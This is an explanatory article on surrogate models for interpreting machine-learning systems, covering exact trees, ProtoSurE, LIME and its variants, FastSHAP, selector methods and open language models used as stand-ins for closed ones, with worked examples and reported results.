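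Much of an exact tree's size can come from covering inputs that never occur. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that born-again trees contain many regions that do not help to classify samples. An exact tree must match the forest's prediction for every possible input, even a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

Recent work on shrinking ensembles relaxes this demand. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that gives the trees new weights, many of them zero, without changing any decision. It searches for an input on which the reduced ensemble and the original disagree, adds a constraint to correct the disagreement, and repeats until no such input exists. In 2026, Yajima and Matsui limited the guarantee to inputs that resemble the real data, and Akkerman and colleagues limited it further to those on which the original is confident. With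 these limits, the methods can remove more trees. The result is still an ensemble, however, and a forest of 20 trees is not much easier to read than one of 100.

An exact tree that is small enough to read removes Rudin's objection that a surrogate can be wrong about the case at hand. A refused applicant could hold the bank to the tree's rules, since the tree and the forest always make the same decision. The tree matches only the decision, so it doesn't show whether the forest's vote was 51 to 49 or 100 to 0. The method also doesn't extend to neural networks in general. Vidal and colleagues write that exact faithfulness is typically unattainable for neural networks, so surrogates for language models have to be approximate.

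### Prototypes for a language model's classifications

Decision trees suit tables, but a language model's input is text, and a tree that tested for individual words would miss most of the meaning. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) introduces ProtoSurE, a method that compares whole sentences with typical examples called prototypes. It is global in the sense that one surrogate covers all inputs to a particular task, such as deciding whether hotel reviews are positive, but it does not imitate the language model on other tasks.

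ProtoSurE splits a review into sentences and passes each one through an encoder, a ready-made neural network that turns text into lists of numbers. It combines the lists for the words into one list for the sentence, h, giving more weight to words with high attributions in the original model. It then compares h with each prototype p, a list of the same length, by taking the cosine of the angle between them as their similarity, so 1 means they point in the same direction. A linear classifier multiplies the similarities by learned weights, and the totals for all the sentences give the final scores.

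The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences, and training then adjusts them. To make a prototype readable, ProtoSurE displays the training sentence closest to it. In the paper's example, a hotel review has three sentences, about a spotless room, helpful staff and breakfast. Their closest prototypes concern cleanliness, service and breakfast.

| Closest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
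|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The contributions add up to 2.02 for "positive", compared with a score of 0.45 for "negative", so the surrogate classifies the review as positive. A full explanation would also include each sentence's weaker matches with other prototypes.

Training minimises

cross-entropy(ŷ, ỹ) + 0.1 · L_proto + 0.1 · L_div

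where ŷ is the language model's answer and ỹ is the surrogate's prediction. Cross-entropy is large when the surrogate gives a low probability to the language model's answer, so this term rewards fidelity. L_proto is minus the average, over all prototypes, of the similarity between a prototype and its best-matching sentence. It discourages prototypes that resemble nothing in the data. L_div is the average size of the dot product between pairs of prototypes, and it discourages near-duplicates.

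Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE on film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. The originals were four open language models with about 3 to 8 billion weights, small by current standards. ProtoSurE's fidelity, the share of texts on which it agreed with the original, averaged 89.6%. It reached 98.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews but only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia entries. ProtoSurE needed little data. With Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, 128 labelled examples gave 96.5% fidelity, and 1,024 gave 98.4%.

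The 89.6% prediction fidelity has no natural comparison, because the main baselines (SHAP, integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT) give attributions but don't predict the original's answers. A weighted sum of word counts, fitted to the same answers, would have shown how much the prototypes contribute. Hotel reviews may be easy to classify, since people who liked their stay tend to say so in plain words.

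ProtoSurE and the baselines can still be compared on which sentences they rank as most important. Wei and colleagues deleted each method's top-ranked sentence and checked whether the language model changed its answer. Averaged over three of the models, the answer changed 16.5% of the time for ProtoSurE and 13.2% for integrated gradients, the best baseline. The answer usually stayed the same even without ProtoSurE's top sentence, but that needn't count against the explanation, because a review with five complaints is still negative after one is removed.

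ProtoSurE also beat the baselines on every measure of this kind when explaining GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, though some of the margins were tiny. For example, comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the sentences ranked as important are removed. ProtoSurE scored 0.005, and explanations written by GPT-4o-mini itself scored 0.004. Both scores are close to zero, so they are weak evidence about which method is better.

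ProtoSurE still has a trade-off between fidelity and complexity. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and found that using more generally improved the match with the original's reasoning, as measured by deletions of this kind. A person can read through 10 prototypes and get an idea of the whole surrogate, but with 4,000 they can only look up the few that matter for one review. This makes the larger surrogate more like a tool for explaining single decisions.

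Wei and colleagues used the language model's internal layers to compute the attributions that guide the surrogate, so this part of the method needs more than query access. Leaving the attributions out lowers fidelity only slightly; for Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 91.9% to 91.1%.

A harder problem is that the encoder is itself an opaque neural network. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the wording of the breakfast sentence in the example, in which the writer complains that the buffet had only a few cold pastries, then praises the coffee. The surrogate counts the sentence as 0.45 in favour of "positive" because it resembles the breakfast prototype. A reader can follow that calculation exactly but can't tell whether the encoder responded to the praise for the coffee or only to the subject of breakfast.

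## Explaining single decisions while the original runs

A global surrogate can describe a lender's general policy accurately but still give the wrong explanation for the decision about a particular applicant. To explain that decision, a builder can instead fit a local surrogate by sending the original model a few thousand extra queries based on the applicant's case.

### How LIME works

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME first describes the case in terms a person can read, even if the original model uses quite different features. It describes a text by the words it contains and an image by its patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

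1. Make several thousand altered copies of the case by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
2. Run each copy through the original and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the case.
4. Fit a weighted sum with at most K terms to the recorded outputs, and show those terms as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

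L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

Here f is the original and z runs over the altered copies. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the case and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 gets 0.02. The penalty Ω is zero for up to K terms and infinite beyond that. Finding the best K terms exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refits those terms by least squares.

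In 2016, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of a Google image classifier took about ten minutes.

To check the explanations against a known answer, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers that used at most ten words for any product review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the words a simple model uses, but it can't show how well LIME does on a model that nobody can read.

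Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people spot a bad model. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to call anything on snow a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME can easily reveal that a model relies on snow, because snow occupies particular patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone is spread evenly across all patches.

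Another experiment used two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts, partly by relying on message-header words such as "Posting". The second, trained without many of these misleading words, scored 88.6%. On a separate set of religious websites, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. People with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier after reading six explanations for each, even though the worse one had the higher held-out score.

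### The choice of neighbourhood

LIME's explanation depends on how far from the case the copies range. Suppose the original computes f(x) = x³ and the case is x = 0. Draw samples evenly between −w and w, and fit a straight line by least squares. The line passes through the origin, and its slope is

E[x · x³] / E[x²] = (w⁴/5) / (w²/3) = 0.6w²

When the width w is 0.5, the fitted line's slope is 0.15, and when w is 2, it is 2.4. The true slope at x = 0 is 0. A reader would conclude from the first line that x barely matters and from the second that it matters a great deal. Fidelity doesn't help to choose between them, because R² is 0.84 at every width.

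LIME's default width can be very large. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) note in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that it is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, or about 2.7 for 13 features, which they do not consider truly local.

Burger tested how a wide neighbourhood can hide a surrogate's errors near the case being explained. Using a neural network that separates two crescents of points, Burger fitted a logistic regression around each of 50 points to which the network gave nearly equal probabilities for both classes. The mean squared gap between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 across the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the case. Only 4.3% of the samples fell that close, so the overall score mostly described points further away. The error was also large at the case itself, where the surrogate's probability was off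 by 0.19 on average.

How the samples combine features also matters. In a second experiment, Burger explained 250 decisions a random forest made on the Adult census records. The reference explanations used real records similar to each case. Shuffling each column of those records separately, which breaks the links between features, barely changed the surrogates' error on held-out records. But it changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% for a fresh draw from the same records.

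With LIME's own sampling, the top feature differed from the reference in 90.0% of cases, and the error rose from 0.0064 to 0.0172. LIME's samples differed from the reference in several ways, including how widely they spread and how often they were unlike any real record, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

Other methods choose different neighbourhoods. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares six of them on the same network and point. LIME centres its samples on the case, while GSLS centres them on the nearest point that gets the opposite decision. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, holds some of the case's features fixed and varies the rest. On one census record, LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

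Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that researchers built these methods before defining the problem they were meant to solve. This seems right, and it means that neither of the conflicting explanations has to be wrong. A refused applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan needs samples that reach the cut-off, as GSLS provides. An analyst checking whether small errors in the applicant's file could have affected the result needs samples very close to her data. Either explanation is hard to interpret without a description of its neighbourhood.

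### Surrogates that can bend

A straight line fits a curved model badly over all but the smallest neighbourhoods, so several recent methods replace it. HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, uses a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to the point t and then rises in a straight line. For x³ between −2 and 2, hinges at −1 and 1 would let the surrogate be flat in the middle and slope at both ends. HF-LIME also samples differently. LIME scatters copies of the input widely and gives the distant ones little weight, while HF-LIME picks a random direction and distance for each sample so that most samples lie close to the input.

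Across five datasets and three types of original, HF-LIME's typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, and its error was 47.0% lower than LIME's. Better sampling therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the hinges remove about a third of the remaining error. HF-LIME's error still depends on the width. For a random forest trained on wine data, it was 0.005 at a width of 0.1 and 0.065 at LIME's default width.

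*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a tree with soft splits, whereas an ordinary tree might treat incomes of 29,999 and 30,001 completely differently. The method grows an ordinary tree on LIME's weighted samples, rewrites it as a small neural network, and replaces each hard threshold with a smooth curve. It then adjusts the thresholds and leaf values together to match the original model more closely.

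The table compares this neural tree with LIME's usual linear surrogate and with an ordinary tree. The original is always a neural network with four hidden layers. Stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same case from repeated runs, so 1 means the features keep the same relative weights.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
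|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

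The neural tree has the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, but on Ames Housing the linear surrogate beats it easily. Stability drops most on Digits. The paper suggests that some variation between runs could be useful, since it raises the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That may help a researcher who compares many runs, but a loan applicant receives only one explanation and cannot know that another run would have given her a different one.

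### Local distillation

In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) use the black box to guide how they fit a separate linear model for each case. The linear model, rather than the black box, then makes the prediction, so this isn't strictly a surrogate explainer, but it offers a new way to decide which cases count as close.

The method compares predictions instead of features. A past case gets a large weight if the black box's prediction for it is close to its prediction for the new case. A patient's model therefore relies mainly on patients with similar predicted risk, even if their ages and symptoms differ. Leaving out constant factors, the linear model g minimises

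Σ Sⱼ ( yⱼ − g(xⱼ) )² + (μ/√n) ( f(x*) − g(x*) )² + a penalty that keeps g short

The first term fits the true outcomes yⱼ of past cases, with weights Sⱼ that add up to 1. The second pulls g towards the black box's prediction for the new case, x*. The strength of this pull depends on n, the effective number of past cases in the neighbourhood, and on μ, the error of an ordinary linear model divided by the error of the black box. If μ is 1 or less, the black box is no more accurate than the linear model, and the method uses the linear model for every case.

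Craig and colleagues illustrate this by predicting the fuel economy of cars, with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, as the black box. There μ was 2.03 and n was typically 141, so the pull towards the black box had a weight of about 0.17, compared with 1 for all the past cars combined. The mean squared error was 10.81 for a single linear model, 5.25 for TabPFN and 5.59 for local distillation. Over 17 datasets, local distillation recovered a median of 94% of TabPFN's improvement over the linear model, and 72% in the worst case. These figures measure how accurate the predictions were, not how closely they matched TabPFN's.

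Craig and colleagues test which parts of an explanation are reliable by adding a little random noise to the objective, refitting the model 100 times and counting how often each feature stays in. For one car, weight and model year stayed in every time, the number of cylinders 75% of the time and horsepower 70%. The check matters more when there are many features. In a study of breast tumours with 17,322 candidate genes, the typical local model used 94 genes, of which only about 15 stayed in for more than 90% of the refits.

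Craig and colleagues also prove that a small change in one past outcome can alter a feature's chance of selection only slightly. Both the proof and the refits hold the weights on past cases fixed, so neither covers changes in the neighbourhood.

This limits what an applicant could do with the explanation. The linear model produced her result, so it describes that decision accurately. But if her income rises and she applies again, the black box's prediction for her will change, and so will the past cases that count as close. She will get a new linear model, and she may not be able to use the old model's weight on income to work out how much the raise helped.

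### Images and sound

A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and LIME copes by explaining patches. DAX, a method from Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*, works on the pixels directly. For each image, it trains two small neural networks on 6,000 copies with random segments removed. The mask network gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The student network receives the image multiplied by this mask and tries to reproduce the original's score. The basic version minimises

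( f(z) − student( z × mask(z) ) )² + a penalty on the size of the mask

plus a term that keeps the overall spread of the student's scores close to the original's. Without the penalty, the mask network could set every pixel to 1 and explain nothing. DAX needs the student because adjusting a mask by gradient descent requires a model whose internal arithmetic is available, and query access to the original doesn't provide that. Once training ends, DAX discards the student and displays the masked image.

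Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the highlighted areas with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They scored the overlap as the area common to both divided by the area covered by either. For a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, the best version of DAX scored 34.1%, LIME 26.8% and RISE 31.1%. RISE averages many random masks, weighted by the original's scores. For audio, where the task was to locate the original recording between noise added at both ends, DAX scored 24.1% and LIME 17.0%.

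Overlap is a questionable measure because an explanation can score well by highlighting the object, whether or not the original used it. A faithful explanation of the wolf classifier would highlight snow and score close to zero. Deletion is a better test. Bhattacharya and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels in order of importance and queried the vision transformer again. DAX did somewhat better than LIME, scoring 0.302 against LIME's 0.340 (lower is better).

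### Explainers trained in advance

LIME, HF-LIME and DAX start from scratch for each case. An explainer can instead be trained once, on many cases, and then explain a new case in a single pass. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) does this for Shapley values. Computing these values exactly takes one output for each subset of features, which is 4,096 outputs for 12 features and about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96.

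The obvious approach would be to compute Shapley values for thousands of cases and train a network to imitate them, but that would be far too slow. FastSHAP uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. It trains a network φ to minimise

E[ ( v(s) − v(0) − Σ φᵢ )² ]

Here s is a random subset of the features, v(s) is the output when only those features are known, and v(0) is the output when none are. The sum adds up the attributions of the features in s. Very small and very large subsets come up most often, according to a formula that makes Shapley values the best solution.

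Suppose the output for a loan applicant is v(0) = 0.30 when no features are known, and knowing only her income and missed payments raises it to 0.70. If the explainer φ gives these two features attributions of 0.10 and 0.25, they add up to 0.35 instead of 0.40, and the squared error is 0.0025. Training reduces such errors across many applicants and subsets of features without using true Shapley values. The attributions for all the features should also add up to the full change in the output. If there are three features and their attributions fall short by a total of 0.06, FastSHAP can add 0.02 to each.

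Most models can't take an input with features missing, so by default FastSHAP gets v(s) from another model, a surrogate trained to predict the original's output from inputs with random features hidden. The attributions then describe this surrogate, and errors can come from either the surrogate or the explainer.

On an eight-core machine with one graphics processor, FastSHAP explained 1,000 small photographs in about 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes. Training FastSHAP took 694 minutes, so it saves time overall only after about 1,530 images. On a second set of images, training was faster and KernelSHAP was slower, so FastSHAP saved time after only about 135 images.

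On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues could compare FastSHAP's results with nearly exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model per case to match FastSHAP's accuracy on three datasets, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Sampling methods can run more queries on a case that looks doubtful, while FastSHAP gives its one answer just as quickly even for an applicant unlike anyone in its training data. The owner also has to retrain FastSHAP whenever the original model changes.

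### Selectors that encode the answer

Some explainers trained in advance pick a few important features instead of scoring all of them. A selector network chooses the features, and a predictor network tries to reach the right answer from those alone. If the predictor succeeds, the selected features seem to contain the relevant information. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this reasoning fails when the two networks train together.

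Their clearest example applies L2X, a method of this kind, to images of handwritten digits. L2X identified the digit 96.0% of the time when it could select only one of an image's 784 pixels. One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit's shape. The selector, which receives the whole image, had learned to encode the digit in the position of the pixel, and the predictor had learned to decode it. For instance, a selector could choose a pixel in the top corner for every 3 and one near the bottom for every 8.

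Better training makes this problem worse when the input fully determines the class and there are no more classes than features. Jethani and colleagues prove that in this case, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features uses at most one feature per input.

Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. For example, a lender might judge self-employed applicants by their bank statements and everyone else by their salary. The selector can pick bank statements for the first group and salary for the second. The predictor can use this choice to apply the right rule, so employment status never appears in the explanation. On artificial data with such a feature, three jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, although it mattered in every case.

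The remedy is to train the predictor separately, on inputs with features hidden at random. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information about the answer, so the predictor can't learn to use it as a code. Jethani and colleagues use such a predictor in EVAL-X, to test an existing explainer's selections, and in REAL-X, to train a new selector.

Under EVAL-X, accuracy from the single pixels L2X selected fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Accuracy from REAL-X's selections fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next method's was 2.29. All these selectors learned from the true labels. To explain a particular original, the builder would train them on the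 original's outputs instead.

EVAL-X has a weakness with very short explanations. Its training hides each of an image's 784 pixels with a probability of one half, which leaves about 392 visible. EVAL-X therefore almost never trains on an image with a single visible pixel and has to extrapolate. But when Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate models trained for each subset of features, the results were similar.

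FastSHAP avoids this kind of code because the model that supplies v(s) is trained separately, on subsets that the explainer doesn't choose. DAX is more exposed because its mask network and student train together, so the student could learn to infer the score from the shape of the mask. Its deletion test gives some protection because it uses the response of the original model, which never learned such a code, to the missing pixels.

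## Using an open language model to explain a closed one

Researchers who can reach a leading language model only through its interface often study an open model with published weights instead, and hope that their findings also apply to the closed one. Unlike ProtoSurE and the other surrogates described so far, the open model is not fitted to the closed model's outputs. If the two behave alike, this is probably because they learned from similar text. The open model is also hard to interpret, but researchers can look inside it and run it thousands of times at little cost.

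Chlenski and colleagues at Meta treated an open model as a surrogate for the closed original and tested how much carries over from one model to the other.

### Putting two models on the same scale

Two language models' activations are hard to compare directly because the lists of numbers may differ in length, the same position can mean different things in each, and the closed model's list is hidden. Log-odds avoid these problems by reducing each list to one number that outsiders can compute from the log-probabilities of the two answers. Either log-probability alone would be less useful, since it also changes when an unrelated word becomes more likely.

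The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions, each with a passage and an answer of true or false. For each answer, the team added up the probabilities of nine variants, such as "True" and "TRUE". They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and took the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. A prompt with eight sentences takes nine runs. The whole set contained 27,516 sentences, including instructions and questions.

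Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of fidelity:

- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds on the same questions.
- Attribution fidelity compares their attributions for the same deleted sentences.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares internal measurements, such as how far a deletion shifts each model's activations. Both models must be open.
- Cross-level fidelity compares an internal measurement in the surrogate with the attributions in the original. Only the surrogate must be open.

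For two-answer tasks, each score is an r², which suits models whose log-odds differ in scale. On BoolQ, the log-odds exceeded 30 for GPT-4.1 but stayed below 10 for a small Llama model.

### How much carried over

The study covered 11 models from four families. The team ran five open models themselves: four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and Llama 3.1-8B. They used the other six through APIs and treated them as closed. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are actually closed, and all three are well behind the best models of late 2026. The other three are larger Llama models, which have public weights but were too big for the team's hardware.

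Over all 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Between open and closed models, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. An open model's attributions therefore typically accounted for about 40% of the variation in a closed model's. Individual pairs varied widely. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights matched each other with an r² of 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions, while the smallest Qwen model matched every other model poorly, including larger Qwen models.

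Random variation explains almost none of the shortfall in attributions. Closed models don't always return the same numbers twice, so the team repeated every measurement five times and estimated that this noise alone would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for any pair. A closed model can also change between studies. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier.

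Some of the agreement is trivial. Deleting the question makes most models less likely to give their original answer, regardless of the passage. When the team shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role and position, and the same correct answer and model answers, the median r² was still 0.175. On passage sentences alone, it was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models do share some sensitivity to content. They share less of it at the word level, where attribution fidelity fell to 0.168 when the team deleted single words instead of sentences.

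### Agreement on answers and agreement on confidence

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models often give the same answer for different reasons. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because questions with different answers greatly raise prediction fidelity.

Suppose two models' log-odds average +4 when the right answer is "true" and −4 when it is "false". Within each group, each model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, but the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated. If the groups are the same size, the covariance over all questions is 16 and each model's variance is 16 + 4 = 20. The r² is then (16/20)² = 0.64, although it is zero within either group. A constant gap between the groups doesn't raise the r² for attributions, because it cancels when one log-odds is subtracted from another.

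The table gives the median r² on BoolQ after the team separated the questions by their correct answer.

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models correct | 0.883 | 0.586 |
| Both correct, answer is true | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both correct, answer is false | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears within each answer. Among questions that both models got right, it reverses, and for a given answer the models agree more about which sentences matter than about how confident to be. The reversal calls for some caution because removing every question that either model got wrong narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower the r² for predictions.

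Attribution fidelity matters most to someone borrowing an explanation, and the table gives no reason to expect it to be much above one half. Prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose between surrogates, because the two measures ranked the 55 pairs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### Matching attention patterns

Researchers with an open model can also look at its attention weights, which determine how much information the model draws from each earlier word. These weights were very similar across the open models. When the team averaged them over all layers, the median r² between pairs of models was 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model matched the others fairly well.

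One model's attention to a sentence explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. This is partly because attention weights are never negative, while attributions have a sign, so a sentence that supports "false" may get as much attention as one that supports "true". If we ignore the sign, attention explains about 20% of the variation in the size of the attributions. That falls to 14% on passage sentences and 11% after adjusting for their length. A researcher can therefore learn a little from attention about how much a sentence matters, but almost nothing about which answer it favours.

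Another internal measurement does better. An attribution is the product of three numbers:

attribution = length of the shift in activations × length of the true–false direction × cosine of the angle between them

The second number is fixed for each model. The open models agreed well on the length of the shift, with a median r² of 0.843, but poorly on the cosine, at 0.201. Much of the agreement on length came from the form of the prompt, since deleting an instruction shifts every model's activations a long way but hardly changes the answer. On passage sentences, agreement on length fell to 0.599, but the length of the shift in an open model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, about three times as much as attention did.

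Chlenski and colleagues call their overall finding an "access–validity inversion", meaning that the signals that need the most access are stable across models but provide little evidence of what causes the answer. This describes attention well, but it is too strong as a general rule, given the result for passage sentences. The study also doesn't show whether a mechanism found inside Llama exists in GPT-4o, because deleting sentences doesn't identify mechanisms.

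### Other tasks

The ordering held on three other benchmarks, though the figures differ a great deal.

| Benchmark | Task | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two options fills a blank | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, three rounds | Decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or neither | 0.443–0.531 | 0.265–0.308 |
| RACE | Answer a four-option reading question | 0.791 | 0.334 |

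ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their scores use the RV coefficient, a version of r² for several log-odds at once. The size of these scores can't be compared with the others. They are also less certain, because the interfaces returned only the 19 most likely words. Unlikely answers were often left out, so the team had to fill in low values for them. On ANLI, between 13.5% and 51% of the closed models' answer scores were missing. BoolQ had far fewer gaps, and there the team excluded the affected cases, which tended to be those where a closed model was most certain.

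On 400 ANLI prompts, the team also replaced the instructions with ten alternatives and compared how the log-odds shifted. Across all pairs of models, the average r² for these shifts was 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from the same developer, had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 under the new instructions but only 0.095 for the shifts. An open model is therefore probably a poor guide to how a closed one will respond to rewording.

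### When the open model points to the right sentence

Qwen2.5-14B has an average r² of 0.4 as a surrogate for GPT-4o, but it is much more useful on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Picking a sentence at random would match 29% of the time in the top third, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would match 63%.

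This screen needs nothing from the closed model, and it worked for all six closed models, with match rates of 76% to 86% in the top third. Qwen's confidence did not work as a screen. The median match rate across the six closed models was 57% on the third of questions where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the rest.

The screen works mainly when the answer is "true", probably because one sentence often states such an answer outright. A "false" answer may depend on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences can't reveal. A more serious problem is that when a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. Auditors usually want to know why a model made a mistake, and a more accurate surrogate helps least in those cases.

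### Explanations borrowed from cheaper models

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models*, are much more favourable, reporting that explanations made from cheaper models can have over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made from the expensive model itself. They run LIME on a cheap model and use the resulting weighted sum to explain the expensive one. They do this to reduce cost. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), running LIME with 5,000 altered copies of a 1,000-token input costs about $12.50.

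The main measure is fidelity, or how often the weighted sum gives the same label as the expensive model on altered copies of the input, compared with the fidelity of a sum fitted directly to the expensive model. On sentences from film reviews, the sum fitted to Qwen2.5-7B matched GPT-4o's label 89.3% of the time. The sum fitted to GPT-4o scored about 92%, so the Qwen sum had 97% of its fidelity.

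Matching labels is a much easier test than matching attributions. Suppose a review has three complaints, and two sums each start at +0.5, with a total above zero meaning "positive". One subtracts 3, 1 and 1 for the complaints, and the other subtracts 1, 1 and 3. Any one complaint makes either total negative, so both sums give the same label to all eight copies of the review that can be made by keeping or deleting each complaint. But the first complaint has the largest effect in one sum and the third has the largest in the other, and the two sets of attributions have a correlation of −0.5.

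The film-review scores also have a high baseline. The sum from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, matched GPT-4o only 26.4% of the time. Because there are only two labels, reversing all its answers would raise that to 73.6%. LIME and KernelSHAP get almost identical scores with this model, which suggests that it gives nearly every copy the same label. If so, always giving the other label, without reading the sentence, would score about 74%. Against GPT-4o Mini, the reversed answers would score 87.3%, slightly higher than the 86.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

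How well the sum matches a closed model also depends on the task. On four-option high-school chemistry questions, the sum fitted to Qwen2.5-7B matched GPT-4o only 58.6% of the time. Sums fitted to the Qwen and Llama models matched those same models 86% to 90% of the time.

Liu, Yu and Zhang screen for such cases in two stages. They first test a cheap model on a sample of inputs and accept it only if its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own, so results above 90% are partly due to this selection. They then use the cheap model's explanation only when both models give the same answer to the unaltered input. Otherwise they pay for the expensive model's explanation. Using both stages saves up to 88% of the cost of explaining GPT-4o.

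The second stage raised the chemistry score from 58.6% to 73.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.5% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The smaller model has a fourteenth of the weights, yet the gap between the two shrank from 9.1 points to 4.0. This suggests much of the screened score comes from starting with the same answer. The Meta study found a similar but smaller effect on attributions, whose r² rose from 0.451 to 0.586 on questions both models got right.

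The two papers share no task, so we can't tell exactly how much each factor contributes to the difference between their results. Most of the difference seems to come from the measures used, since the 90% figure is a ratio of label-matching scores and the Meta figure is an r² for attributions. Screening and easy tasks also widen the gap.

An experiment on shortening prompts gives a better idea of how useful borrowed attributions are. Liu, Yu and Zhang removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompt, least important first, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy. Averaged over eight tasks, GPT-4o's own explanations let them remove 60% of the examples, and borrowed explanations 55%, which they describe as 91.7% of the performance. But they could remove 46% by choosing examples at random, so the borrowed explanations gave about 65% of the gain over random removal that GPT-4o's own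 explanations did. That is useful for saving money, and it is more consistent with the Meta results than the 90% figure is.

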